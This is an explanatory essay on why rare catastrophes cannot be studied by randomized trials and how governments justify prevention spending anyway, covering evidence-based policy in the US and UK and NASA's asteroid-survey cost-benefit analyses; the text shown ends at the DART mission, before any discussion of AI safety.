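# How governments justify spending on catastrophe prevention without trial evidence, and what that implies for AI safety

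## Why rare catastrophes leave no trial evidence

Catastrophe prevention is spending that aims to make a rare and very harmful event less likely, or less harmful if it happens. Governments pay astronomers to look for asteroids that could hit the Earth. They stockpile drugs against diseases that hardly any living doctor has treated, help other countries guard and dismantle nuclear warheads, and regulate industries whose worst accidents may happen once in a thousand years. Since 2023, several governments have also funded AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI systems and research their risks.

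No experiment can show that any of these programmes has prevented a catastrophe. Some funders, particularly philanthropists who give to health and anti-poverty work, want experimental proof before they pay. A funder's evidence bar is the kind and strength of evidence it requires, and people who work on AI safety disagree with their critics about where to set it. Critics object that nobody has shown that the work lowers any risk. Defenders answer that governments never required such evidence for asteroid surveys or drug stockpiles. Who is right depends partly on what trials can show and why they can't be run for catastrophes.

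### What a trial measures

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers choose at random which people, villages or hospitals receive an intervention, then compare their outcomes with those of an untreated control group. The control group is used to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the treated group without the treatment. A patient who takes a drug and recovers might have recovered anyway, and nobody can observe the same patient without the drug. But when many patients are divided at random, the two groups will resemble each other in age, wealth and severity of illness, and also in traits that no one recorded. If their outcomes then differ by more than luck would explain, the drug is the likely cause.

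A randomized trial needs many subjects. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* (2025), drawing on the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, points out that randomization ensures balance between groups only on average over repeated trials. Any single small trial can have unbalanced groups, and randomizing just two patients would reveal almost nothing about a treatment.

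Medicine came to rely on trials because weaker evidence kept misleading doctors. Smith and Pell (2003) give the example of hormone replacement therapy in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, a satirical paper with a serious point. Women who took the hormones had less heart disease than women who did not, so doctors recommended the hormones even to healthy women. Trials then showed that the hormones raised the risk of heart disease, and that the earlier comparison had been biased.

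Development economists began using trials in the 1990s for much the same reason, since a village that receives loans or textbooks is also changing in many other ways. Michael Kremer, Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for this work, and the charity evaluator GiveWell relies on such trials when it recommends where donors should give. Governments run trials on only a small part of what they fund.

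### Three questions in one demand

Someone who asks for evidence that a programme deserves money may be asking whether the hazard is real, whether the measure would work, or whether it is worth its cost. Hazard evidence concerns whether the catastrophe can happen, how often, and how severe it would be. Efficacy evidence concerns whether the measure would reduce the likelihood of the catastrophe or the harm it causes. Judging whether the measure is worth its cost requires both kinds of evidence, the price, and an idea of what else the money could buy.

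We can have evidence that a hazard is real without evidence that a precaution against it would work, and vice versa. Craters prove that asteroids hit the Earth, but they don't show whether a spacecraft could push one aside. Engineers can measure how much radiation a fallout shelter's concrete walls block without knowing whether a war is coming. Even a precaution that works against a real hazard may not be worth its cost if a cheaper one would provide most of the same protection.

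A trial on a common disease provides evidence about both the hazard and the remedy. The control group shows how often the disease strikes, and comparing it with the treated group shows whether the drug helps. People used to trials may therefore not notice that these are different kinds of evidence. For catastrophes, the two come separately and differ a good deal in quality, which allows bad arguments on both sides. An advocate can respond to doubts about a remedy with vivid evidence of the hazard, and a sceptic can treat the lack of evidence that a remedy works as evidence that the hazard isn't real.

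### How large the trial would have to be

Suppose that a disaster strikes any one unit (a city, say, or a reactor) with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each year, and that some measure halves this to 1 in 2,000. How long would a trial need to notice? By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The standard formula for the size of each arm is

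$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is the yearly risk without the measure and $p_2$ the risk with it. The two $z$ values come from the normal curve and equal 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power, so the squared sum is about 7.85. Then

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.000999 + 0.00049975)}{(0.0005)^2} \approx 47{,}000$$

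The trial would need about 47,000 unit-years in each arm, where a unit-year is one unit watched for one year. If the units were the world's 195 or so countries, split evenly between the arms, the trial would take roughly 480 years.

For small risks that the measure halves, the formula simplifies to $n \approx 47/p_1$, so the trial must run until about 47 disasters have occurred in the control arm and about 24 in the treated arm. A rarer hazard makes the trial longer but doesn't change that count. The control arm needs about 4,700 unit-years if the risk is 1 in 100, and 47 million if it is 1 in a million. Even a measure that completely removed a 1-in-1,000 risk would need a trial of nearly 8,000 unit-years per arm, with about eight disasters in the control arm.

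In *Science and Its Limits*, an essay from the mid-1980s, the physicist Alvin Weinberg described the same problem with low doses of radiation. Any mutations that 100 millirems cause in mice are so rare that demonstrating them convincingly would take many millions of animals. Weinberg thought this was possible in principle but hopeless in practice.

### One planet

A trial of measures against a global catastrophe would have only one unit, the world. Nobody can withhold an asteroid survey from half of the Earth. Splitting the world into countries helps with local disasters, but a trial also requires that treating one unit doesn't affect the others, and a country that stops an outbreak at its source protects its neighbours too. The 47 disasters are a further problem, because researchers learn from a trial's failures, and a large enough catastrophe would end the study and kill the people running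 it.

A long period without a catastrophe is a poor substitute for trial evidence that a prevention programme works. If the yearly risk of a global catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through eighty years without one is about 92%. If a programme halves that risk, the chance rises to about 96%. Eighty years without a catastrophe are therefore only about 1.04 times as likely if the programme works as if it does nothing, so they give an official almost no evidence of its success.

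Accident rates are easier to estimate for reactors because there are hundreds of them. Weinberg noted that the world's light-water reactors, the most common type, had run for some 1,500 reactor-years since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 without another core melt. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 reactor-years, there would have been only a 22% chance of a run that long without one. This is weak evidence that the rate is lower, but it grows by hundreds of reactor-years every calendar year. Weinberg therefore wrote that "time, so to speak, annihilates uncertainty" about how often accidents happen. Evidence about catastrophes that would affect the whole world grows by only one year per calendar year, because there is only one world to observe.

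### Parachutes

Some measures need no trial, and the standard example is the parachute. Smith and Pell searched medical databases for trials of parachutes, found none, and jokingly suggested that the most radical advocates of trials volunteer for one. Many doctors have since cited the joke as a serious argument.

In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) propose judging whether a trial is needed by comparing how fast a condition improves with and without treatment. In one case, a child has had a bead stuck in one nostril for two hours. The mother covers the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out within ten seconds. The ratio of the two rates is about 1,440. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that a ratio above 10 very probably reflects a real effect, because hidden differences between patients seldom produce one so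 large. In the hormone case the ratio was only around 2. They also rank conditions by how predictable their untreated course is, from stable ones, such as a lodged bead, to "a possible future event", such as a stroke.

Parachutes pass this test easily, because a long fall without one nearly always kills and a fall with one hardly ever does. In *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018), Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues planned the trial that Smith and Pell had called for. They assumed that 99% of the control group would die or suffer major injury and that parachutes would cut this by 95%, so seven people in each arm gave them 99% power. By contrast, the measure in the worked example needs 47,000 unit-years because its ratio is only 2, the size at which the hormone studies went wrong, and the event it is meant to prevent may never happen.

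Yeh and colleagues screened 92 people for their parachute trial, most of them airline passengers in mid-flight, and 23 agreed to jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack. All 23 jumped from a parked biplane or helicopter, from an average height of 0.6 metres. Nobody in either group was hurt, so the parachutes made no difference. The trial was a joke with a serious point, that when people already believe in a treatment, a trial may enrol only those with little to gain from it. Catastrophe prevention has a similar problem, because a drill or pilot project that is safe to run may involve too little danger to show whether a measure would work in a real catastrophe.

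The analogy has a poor record in medicine. Xu and Prasad (2022), in *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine*, reviewed papers from 2016 to 2020 that cited either parachute study and found 21 that likened a particular medical practice to a parachute. Researchers had completed trials on 14 of these practices. By Xu and Prasad's count, the trials refuted seven of the claims, supported five and gave mixed results on two. One of the refuted claims was about vitamin D for critically ill patients. The most effective of the supported treatments improved outcomes by 44 percentage points, compared with more than 99.999 for a parachute. Some of the trials match the claims only loosely. For example, Xu and Prasad count a claim about scanning critically ill patients as refuted by a trial that compared whole-body scans with selective ones. Still, doctors who invoked the parachute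 were wrong often enough that their confidence is weak evidence that a practice works.

The defence also conflates two reasons for not having a trial. A trial of parachutes is unnecessary because their effect is obvious, while a trial of asteroid defence is impossible because there is only one Earth. It is fair not to fault a programme for lacking an impossible trial, but evidence that the programme works still has to come from somewhere else.

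### What can still be tested

A catastrophe usually requires several things to go wrong, and an experimenter can often test them one at a time. A component test is an experiment on one step in preventing a catastrophe, not on the catastrophe itself. NASA ran one in 2022, when its DART spacecraft struck a harmless asteroid and changed the asteroid's orbit.

Testing a component can take far fewer observations than testing the whole system. If a nuclear plant melts down only when four safeguards fail together, and each fails independently in one of every ten emergencies, the chance of a meltdown in an emergency is 1 in 10,000. A trial of the whole plant would need about 470,000 emergencies per arm to detect a halving of that risk. An engineer could also halve the risk by improving one safeguard so that it fails in one of every twenty emergencies, and could demonstrate that improvement with about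 430 tests per arm.

The estimated saving assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If a flood knocks out all four in one emergency out of 1,000, the real risk is eleven times the estimate, and the improved safeguard lowers it by less than 5%, even though the component test was sound.

Reactor engineers have faced this problem too. In probabilistic risk assessment, they list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident (a pump that does not start, an operator who misreads a signal) and combine the frequency of each. The physicist Norman Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used this method to estimate a median of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The core at Three Mile Island melted after about 700 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the chance of a melt that early was between 3% and 4%. Weinberg reports that differences between that reactor and the ones Rasmussen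 had studied could explain most of the gap in retrospect, but concedes that analysts can never be certain they have listed every sequence.

Three Mile Island shows the value of near misses, events that go part of the way to a catastrophe and stop. A near miss tests the links in the chain together, including ones that no analyst had thought of. Smaller events of the same kind also help, because minor impacts, local outbreaks and small accidents happen often enough to be counted. Using them to estimate the risk of large events requires an assumption about how the two relate, and the result can depend mostly on that assumption. In the worst accident that Rasmussen's study considered, 10 million people would be exposed to radiation, and 1,500 of them would later develop cancer each year. Almost all of those cancers would come from yearly doses below 1,000 millirems, where, as Weinberg notes,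 the risk is very hard to estimate.

Agencies cannot wait for better data. The National Academies, introducing Weinberg's essay, describe a "regulator's dilemma": the law obliges agencies to regulate hazards for which science often cannot supply the facts. Governments have met it with a handful of substitutes for trial evidence:

- event rates, such as counts of craters and nearby asteroids, from which astronomers work out how often impacts occur
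- animal studies, for drugs against diseases that no researcher could ethically give to volunteers
- output counts, which record what a programme does (warheads dismantled) where nobody can measure the outcome it seeks (no attack)
- attack models, which calculate how many people would survive a nuclear strike with and without shelters
- break-even analysis, which asks how likely or how harmful a disaster must be for a measure to pay for itself
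- expert judgement, in which specialists put a probability on an event that none of them has seen

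## How much public spending rests on trials

Most public money goes to programmes that have never been tested in a trial, so officials who fund asteroid surveys or drug stockpiles without trial evidence are following normal government practice. Even laws that require agencies to evaluate their work seldom require a trial. Trials guide spending in a few fields, and campaigners have spent decades trying to extend them to others.

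### The evidence-based policy movement

Evidence-based policy is the effort to make governments test their programmes rigorously, pay for those that work and stop paying for the rest. In the United States it grew out of welfare policy in the 1980s and 1990s, when researchers ran many trials of schemes to move welfare recipients into work. Some raised employment and earnings and reduced the use of public assistance, as Baron (2013) told a congressional committee. Jon Baron led the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, a non-profit that pressed the government to run more such trials and act on the results. Gueron, in *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments*, describes how the welfare trials showed that social experiments did not need the strong financial incentives, tight operational control and small scale that researchers had at first thought necessary.

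Randomized trials later spread to education. In the late 1980s Tennessee randomly assigned more than 11,000 pupils to small or ordinary classes, and in 2002 Congress founded the Institute of Education Sciences, which funds research on what works in teaching.

Presidents of both parties then tried to bring evidence into the budget. George W. Bush's budget office graded about a thousand federal programmes with a questionnaire, the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which covered their purpose, planning, management and results. A programme could earn a good grade without a trial. The Obama administration favoured tiered-evidence grants, which offer the most money to approaches backed by rigorous studies and require recipients to run further studies. According to Brookings (2014), six such initiatives, in areas such as teenage pregnancy and improving low-income schools, had about 700 studies under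 way.

The Evidence Act of 2018 applies more widely but is less demanding. It requires 24 large agencies to appoint evaluation officers, list the questions they need to answer and publish yearly evaluation plans (White House, 2024). The Act defines an evaluation as any assessment that uses "systematic data collection and analysis" to judge effectiveness and efficiency, so an agency can comply without running a trial. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, completed 21 evaluations of its own programmes between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. Thirteen were descriptive and only four measured outcomes or impact, according to GSA's *Capacity Assessment for Evaluation and Evidence Building* (2025).

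The Act does not make funding depend on the findings either. A bill introduced in January 2026 would make certain agencies favour evidence-based practices when they award grants, and would leave the White House budget office to define "evidence-based" (congress.wiki, *Evidence-Based Grantmaking Act*, 2026).

Britain has built similar bodies without a comparable statute. The 12 centres in its What Works Network gather and test evidence on subjects such as schooling, policing and homelessness. In their first ten years they carried out more than 500 trials and evaluations, according to the Evaluation Task Force (2026). The Treasury and the Cabinet Office set up the Task Force in 2021 to improve evaluation across government. It also ran a trial of its own training scheme, which raised trainees' confidence and widened their professional networks, but it is harder to tell whether they went on to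 do better evaluations.

### American cuts in 2025 and 2026

The US government has cut back much of its evaluation work since the second Trump administration took office. By March 2025 the foreign aid agency and the federal personnel office had lost their evaluation units and the Small Business Administration had removed all its evaluators, according to the Data Foundation, a non-profit that tracks federal data and evaluation work. *What's Next for Federal Evidence-Based Policymaking*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that many tiered-evidence programmes also disappeared or were cut deeply. The administration said it wanted to improve efficiency and save money.

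The government cut 170 of the 192 staff at the Institute of Education Sciences and terminated 108 contracts, according to *Institute of Education Sciences*, a December 2026 report by GAO, which audits agencies for Congress. The institute later hired at least nine people, including at least seven who had lost their jobs in the cuts, but GAO found that it still had no strategy or workforce plan. The White House also held back research money that Congress had approved. *After Months of Standstill, Ed. Dept. Announces New Federal Research Funding* (Sawchuk and Lieberman, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the institute announced its first research grant competition in more than 15 months. *Ed. Dept. Meets Research Spending Deadline* (Lieberman, 2026) reported that in September judges ruled against the administration in suits over the withheld money and other education grants, and that by the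 end of that month the institute had spent more than $170 million that was about to expire.

The welfare trials have lost some of their protection too. States that want exemptions from certain federal welfare rules must commission an independent evaluation, and a research office in the health department used to check the designs. In February 2026 Alex Adams, the official in charge, ordered that office to hand its research to the offices that run the programmes, arguing that researchers would do better work closer to the programmes. The Data Foundation, which opposes the move, concedes in its *FACT SHEET* (2026) that the argument has some basis but objects that programme offices would now oversee studies of exemptions they had approved. Independence matters because the results are often disappointing. When the research office reviewed more than 70 home-visiting programmes for families, only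 27 met its criteria for evidence.

The Evidence Act remains in force, and agencies still publish plans under it, such as the *Environmental Protection Agency Draft Fiscal Year 2027 Evidence Plan* (2026). But the plans have become thinner. OMB's *Section 290* (2025), the budget office's current instructions, requires each agency to list three to five priority questions a year and finish each planned activity within 12 months. An agency may list one part of a longer study, but a 12-month limit favours quick analyses over trials that follow people for years.

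### One dollar in a hundred

The best-known estimate of how little spending has been tested comes from *Can Government Play Moneyball?* (2013), a magazine article by Bridgeland and Orszag, two former White House officials, one from each party. They wrote that, by their "rough calculations", "less than $1 out of every $100" of government spending was backed by even basic evidence that the money was wisely spent. That same month, Marketplace's *Could 'Moneyball' solve government fiscal woes?* (2013) quoted Orszag as saying that less than one dollar in a hundred had solid evidence that it achieved its objectives. These are different tests, since a programme can achieve its objectives and still cost too much.

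The article, as quoted in HuffPost's *Washington Should Play Ball*, also reports that since 1990 the government had put 11 large social programmes through randomized trials, and that together they cost more than $10 billion a year. That is roughly 0.3% of the about $3.5 trillion the federal government spent in 2013. By this rough check, the estimate looks about right if "evidence" means a trial of a whole programme. It may even be too high, because ten of the 11 programmes showed weak or no positive effects, and a trial that finds no benefit hardly supports the spending.

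The estimate can't include medical trials, though. Bridgeland and Orszag put health care at about a quarter of federal spending and cite a finding that more than half of treatments lack clear evidence of effectiveness. If only a tenth of the health money bought treatments with clear evidence, that alone would be 2.5% of federal spending, more than double their upper limit.

The estimate is also a share of all federal spending, nearly half of which went on Social Security, defence and interest on the debt in 2013. Nobody needs a trial to learn that a pension raises a pensioner's income, and the government must pay interest regardless of any evaluation. The estimate therefore supports only the claim that most federal money goes to programmes nobody has tested as a whole. It is too rough to serve as a measurement, and it doesn't show that the other 99 dollars in every 100 are wasted.

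### Britain's major projects

Britain has a firmer figure, but it covers evaluation plans, a weaker standard than trials. The Evaluation Task Force's *Government Major Projects Evaluation Review* (2025) covered the 227 projects then in the government's major projects portfolio, with a total lifetime cost of £834 billion. Reviewers requested each project's evaluation plan and scored the plan's aims, methods and management.

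| Type of project | Projects | Any evaluation plan | Robust plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and construction | 68 | 84% | 68% |
| Government transformation and service delivery | 89 | 60% | 27% |
| Information and communications technology | 26 | 69% | 23% |
| Military capability | 44 | 36% | 2% |
| All | 227 | 63% | 34% |

The 2% for military capability is a single project.

A "robust" plan did not have to include a trial. The reviewers also accepted quasi-experimental designs, which compare people or places that received an intervention with similar ones that did not, without assigning them by chance. They accepted theory-based designs, in which evaluators set out the steps by which a project should produce its effects and look for evidence of each one. For a few projects, such as renewals of digital services, they considered a study of how the work was carried out to be enough.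 Because the reviewers were rating plans, a project could count as robust before it had evaluated anything.

The Task Force now says that the share of major projects with good plans rose from 8% in 2019 to 34%. The comparison is unreliable because the 8% was a share of spending, and the 2019 review did not count theory-based designs. The newer figure is 45% as a share of spending, but it includes those designs. Some of the improvement is probably real. After the first round of the review, senior officials wrote to the heads of projects that lacked robust plans and set deadlines, and the share with robust plans rose from 22% to 34%.

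The Evaluation Task Force's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026), published in May, reports that Treasury guidance now requires a robust evaluation plan for every project and that major projects must publish theirs. It gives no new figure for how many projects comply, and it marks as "incomplete" the effort to build evaluation skills inside the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which scrutinises the projects. The next full review, due by March 2028, will cover a different set of projects because NISTA cut the portfolio from 189 projects to about 80 in April (NISTA, 2026).

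### Why defence is different

Trials have worked best where a government provides the same service to many people, can withhold it from some of them for a while, and can soon see what happened to both groups. Job training, tutoring and home visits fit this description, as does some safety regulation. Brookings (2014) describes a trial of workplace inspections in which businesses were chosen at random from about 29,000 that were eligible. Researchers planned to compare later injury rates using existing government records, and the study cost only $153,000. Unlike workplace injuries, the disasters that defence and security programmes guard against are too rare to compare in this way.

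The British figures could therefore mean that evaluation doesn't suit defence. The Task Force noted that military outcomes are harder to define or measure. Darren Jones, then Chief Secretary to the Treasury, went further in his foreword to the major projects report by NISTA (2025), writing that the nation's safety and security are "beyond price". Only two of the 45 military projects in that report had put a money value on their benefits. A year later, only one of 38 had done so, and the 38 projects would cost £305 billion in total. Treating security as literally beyond price would justify any weapon at any cost, and it can't help a minister choose between a submarine and a missile defence system.

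The infrastructure figures suggest that the difficulty of running trials isn't the only reason evaluation is missing. Nobody can build a national railway at random either, yet two thirds of infrastructure projects had robust plans, because their evaluators used other methods. The impact of military projects is arguably harder to measure, since passengers and journey times are easy to count but nobody can observe a war that a weapon deterred. That is a good reason for having no trial and a fair reason for not measuring impact. But it is a poor reason for having no plan at all, as was the case for 28 of the 44 military projects, because evaluators can still check whether the equipment arrived, whether it works and what went wrong along the way.

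There is also evidence for the other reading, that nobody has insisted on evaluation. Project teams told the reviewers that some senior officials regarded evaluation as a "luxury", and many teams had started planning too late to collect the data they needed. Governments often neglect evaluation even where trials fit well. Buck and McGee complain in *Why Government Needs More Randomized Controlled Trials* (2015) that governments know very little about whether thousands of ordinary social programmes work.

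Both readings are partly right. Defence lacks trials mostly because its main outcomes are too rare for trials to measure, but it lacks weaker kinds of evaluation largely because for years nobody required its officials to provide them. An advocate who says that governments seldom require trials is right, but some of that practice is only habit and is not worth copying.

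## Asteroid detection: from impact rates to expected deaths

Asteroids are probably the best measured of the catastrophes that governments try to prevent. They leave craters, show up in telescopes, and move so predictably that astronomers can often work out their positions a century ahead. But no modern city has suffered a large impact, so NASA had to calculate the benefit of a better search.

In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 1 kilometre across. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth. A smaller object could devastate a region but probably not the whole world. By 2002 the search was going well, and NASA asked a team of astronomers and engineers whether it should look for smaller objects too. Their report, *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects*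 (2003), is a cost-benefit analysis, which compares a measure's costs with its benefits, in money where possible.

### Counting asteroids nobody has seen

The team had three ways to estimate how many asteroids there are. Craters on the Moon record past impacts. Astronomers can also take the number a telescope has found and correct it for those it was bound to miss. Or they can check how often a survey picks up asteroids that are already in the catalogue: if 60 of every 100 are, the catalogue is about 60% complete. The craters suggested fewer small asteroids than the other methods did. The team settled on a simple curve,

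$$N(>D) = 942\,D^{-2.354}$$

where $N$ is the number of near-Earth asteroids wider than $D$ kilometres. Halving the diameter gives about five times as many.

About a fifth of these objects have orbits that pass within 7.5 million kilometres of the Earth's, and the team counted only those as potentially hazardous. Each has about a 1 in 120 million chance of hitting the Earth in any year. There should be about 8,400 of them between 141 and 177 metres across, so one that size should hit about every 14,000 years. Objects wider than a kilometre hit about every 500,000 years, and the smallest that can do damage through the atmosphere hit about every 1,000 years.

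The curve was too high for the smaller sizes. It implies about 96,000 near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres. *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (Stokes, Barbee and colleagues, 2017), by a later NASA team, put the number at about 25,000. The 2003 team knew its curve was high, but thought it was within a factor of about two of other estimates.

### What an impact would do

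The estimate of blast damage on land is the most reliable part of the calculation, because scientists have closely studied the similar damage from nuclear explosions. NASA's 2003 team estimated that an asteroid 157 metres across would destroy an area about 40 kilometres in radius. That is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the Earth's surface, and would contain about 58,000 people if six billion were spread evenly over the planet. One such impact every 14,000 years means an average of about four deaths a year. Asteroids of all sizes together account for 61 expected deaths a year, about 51 of them from asteroids that the first survey would still have missed by 2008.

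This figure is an expected loss, the probability of each outcome times its harm, added up over all outcomes. In a typical year, impacts kill no one. When the team repeated the calculation with a map of where people live, only about a quarter of impacts killed anyone. A fatal impact occurred about once in 1,500 years, and one that killed more than a million people about once in 70,000.

Asteroids that fall in the sea can cause tsunamis. The team counted everyone living in the area the wave would flood as a casualty, though it expected most of them to escape and perhaps a tenth to die. The tsunami casualty count is a stand-in for property damage.

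The largest impacts would disrupt the climate of the whole planet. In its central case the team assumed that an asteroid about 1.6 kilometres across would kill 10% of humanity, and that each doubling of the asteroid's mass would add another ten percentage points. Nobody has observed such an event, so the team also calculated a low and a high case for each kind of damage:

| Casualties a year remaining after the first survey | Low | Central | High |
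|---|---|---|---|
| Land impacts | 28 | 51 | 86 |
| Tsunamis | 50 | 156 | 323 |
| Global effects | 3 | 88 | 695 |
| Total as published | 81 | 293 | 1,105 |

The published central and high totals differ by one or two from the sums of their columns. The central total gives the study's best-known result, that about 300 casualties a year would remain, 17% from land impacts, 53% from tsunamis and 30% from global effects. If only a tenth of the people counted in the tsunami row died, the central total would be about 155 deaths.

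The estimate for global effects is the least certain. It ranges from 3 to 695, mostly because nobody knows how big an asteroid must be to cause a worldwide disaster. In the low case the threshold is about 2.5 kilometres, and the first survey would have found 95% of asteroids that size. In the high case the threshold is about 1 kilometre, and the survey would have missed nearly half of the asteroids that size.

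Even the central figure of 88 deaths a year is an average over very rare events. It corresponds to roughly a one-in-nine-million chance each year of an impact that kills around 800 million people. Such an average depends almost entirely on extreme cases that nobody can check, which is a general problem with what statisticians call fat-tailed distributions.

### The price of a search

NASA's 2003 team next simulated 28 search systems, ranging from a 1-metre telescope in Hawaii to combinations of telescopes on the ground and in space. The team tested each system on an artificial population of asteroids over years of simulated observing, including the effects of clouds and moonlight. Cost analysts priced the space telescopes with NASA's standard models and the ground telescopes by comparison with existing ones.

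To compare these prices with the harm, the team used the value of a statistical life, which is the money value of lowering many people's small risks enough to prevent one expected death. It scaled an American figure of about $7 million down to the world's average income, which gave $1.6 million, and added $98,000 per person for lost infrastructure. At these values, 293 casualties a year amount to a loss of about $500 million a year.

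The team recommended a search that would catalogue 90% of potentially hazardous objects wider than 140 metres. This would remove 90% of the risk from asteroids smaller than a kilometre and nearly all the remaining risk from larger ones, reducing total expected casualties to fewer than 30 a year. Several search systems could reach that goal within 20 years for between $236 million and $397 million. In nearly every case the team analysed, the benefits exceeded the total cost within the first year of operation.

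That conclusion holds even if the estimates are far off. If tsunamis did no harm and the low case were right for everything else, there would still be about 31 casualties a year, valued at some $53 million. A search that removed 90% of them would repay even the highest price in eight or nine years. Officials don't need a precise estimate of a hazard if every plausible estimate leads to the same decision.

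### How finding an asteroid lowers the risk

Looking for asteroids could lower the expected death toll from 300 to 30, even without deflecting any of them, because the team reasoned that only undiscovered objects pose a statistical risk. Whether a particular asteroid will hit the Earth this century is already largely settled, and the 1-in-120-million chance reflects what astronomers don't know about it. Once they have tracked it and calculated that it will miss the Earth for the next hundred years, they can exclude it from the expected toll.

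The search prevents deaths only if it finds an asteroid that is going to hit Earth and somebody then deflects it or evacuates the area. NASA's 2003 team assumed that decades of warning would allow the impact to be prevented completely. By the team's rates, the chance that a hazardous object wider than 140 metres will hit in a given century is about 1 in 60. A complete search would therefore have about a 98% chance of finding nothing to deflect, and all of its benefit would come from the other 2%. If deflection worked only half the time, the search would prevent about half as many deaths.

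Asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how observations change the estimate for a single object. Astronomers in Chile discovered it in December 2024, and by late January they gave it a chance of more than 1% of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. On 18 February 2025 NASA put the chance at 3.1%, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Six days later, further observations had reduced the estimate to 0.004%.

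Both the rise and the fall came from narrowing down where the asteroid would be. A few weeks of observations can't fix an orbit exactly, so astronomers could only say that the asteroid would be somewhere within a long, thin region of space on that date. If the region is 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the chance of a hit is about 1%. If further observations shrink the region to 32 Earth-widths and it still includes the Earth, the chance rises to about 3%. If the region then shrinks enough to exclude the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. About 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3% should miss.

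2024 YR4 is about 60 metres across. By the 2003 study's damage estimates, an asteroid of that size would kill about 11,000 people on average if it hit Earth, counting impacts in uninhabited places. On 18 February, the expected toll was therefore about 340 deaths, more than the study's yearly figure for all undiscovered objects together. By 24 February, it was less than one death because the estimated chance of impact had fallen.

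### The 140-metre law and a revised hazard

Congress turned the recommendation into law with the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005, which gave NASA 15 years to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. NASA told Congress in 2007 that it could not afford a new survey, and by the deadline at the end of 2020 it had found fewer than half of these objects.

In the meantime NASA had asked for a new study, in which Stokes and colleagues estimated that about 180 casualties a year would remain in 2023 if the existing surveys kept going. Global effects account for 95% of that total, or about 170 casualties a year, up from 88 in the earlier estimate. Expected casualties from land impacts fell from 51 a year to about 9, and those from tsunamis fell from 156 to one or two.

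These changes came mainly from better models of the damage and new estimates of how often impacts occur. New discoveries can't explain most of them, because by 2017 astronomers had found only about a third of the asteroids wider than 140 metres, far too few to remove nearly all the tsunami risk, and the estimate for global effects rose even though they had found many more of the large asteroids. It is a serious weakness in the method that the damage estimates changed by far more than the count of asteroids did, when no impact had occurred that could test the most severe of them.

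The revision also undermines the original reason for the 140-metre target. In the 2003 estimate, tsunamis made up three quarters of the remaining risk from regional damage, which the target was chosen to reduce. In the 2017 estimate, regional damage causes only about ten casualties a year. Stokes and colleagues still recommended the target and expected it to reduce total casualties from 180 a year to below 80. But at least nine tenths of that reduction must come from finding large asteroids along the way.

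They estimated the cost at $750 million to $2 billion over 9 to 25 years, and concluded that only a search that included space telescopes could meet the target.

### NEO Surveyor

NASA is now building that telescope, called NEO Surveyor. It will observe in infrared light because many dangerous asteroids reflect little sunlight but, according to NASA, glow brightly in the infrared when the Sun heats them. Its lead scientist, Amy Mainzer, told Congress that it would reach the 90% target 10 to 12 years after deployment. Without it, NASA would need at least 30 years, according to *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025).

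Existing surveys would eventually find many of these asteroids, so the telescope's benefit is finding them sooner. As a rough calculation, suppose the yearly toll falls steadily from 180 expected casualties to 80, over 11 years with the telescope and over 30 without it. The telescope then prevents about 950 expected casualties. Stokes and colleagues valued the 180 casualties at $757 million a year, or about $4.2 million each. At that value, the benefit is roughly $4 billion, before any discount for the delay and assuming that deflection works.

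GAO puts the project's total cost at $1.6 billion. The project still appears worth the money, but by a far smaller margin than in 2003, when the benefits seemed to repay the cost within a year. It costs about $1.7 million per expected casualty prevented, hundreds of times what GiveWell's top charities spend to save a life.

In July 2026, GAO reported that NEO Surveyor was within budget and on schedule for its committed launch date of June 2028, though NASA hopes to launch in late 2027. The project had little money in reserve, and problems with its detectors and a new test facility had used up some of the spare time in its schedule. Engineers had also found that they might need three observations of an object, instead of two, to track its orbit well enough. In October, NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade was ready.

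Both the White House and Congress have protected the NEO Surveyor telescope. For fiscal year 2026, the White House requested $3.9 billion for NASA's science programmes, a little over half of what Congress provided, and proposed cancelling two missions to Venus. Yet it requested $266 million for NEO Surveyor, and Congress approved $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. For 2027, the House committee's report provides at least $283.7 million for the telescope (*House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*). The Senate committee has released its own bill as part of talks on full-year funding (The Planetary Society, *Save NASA Science Action Hub*).

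### What DART tested

All of these estimates assume that someone can stop an asteroid once astronomers have found it. NASA's DART mission tested one way to do that on Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. On 26 September 2022, a spacecraft weighing about 580 kilograms crashed into Dimorphos at 6 kilometres a second.

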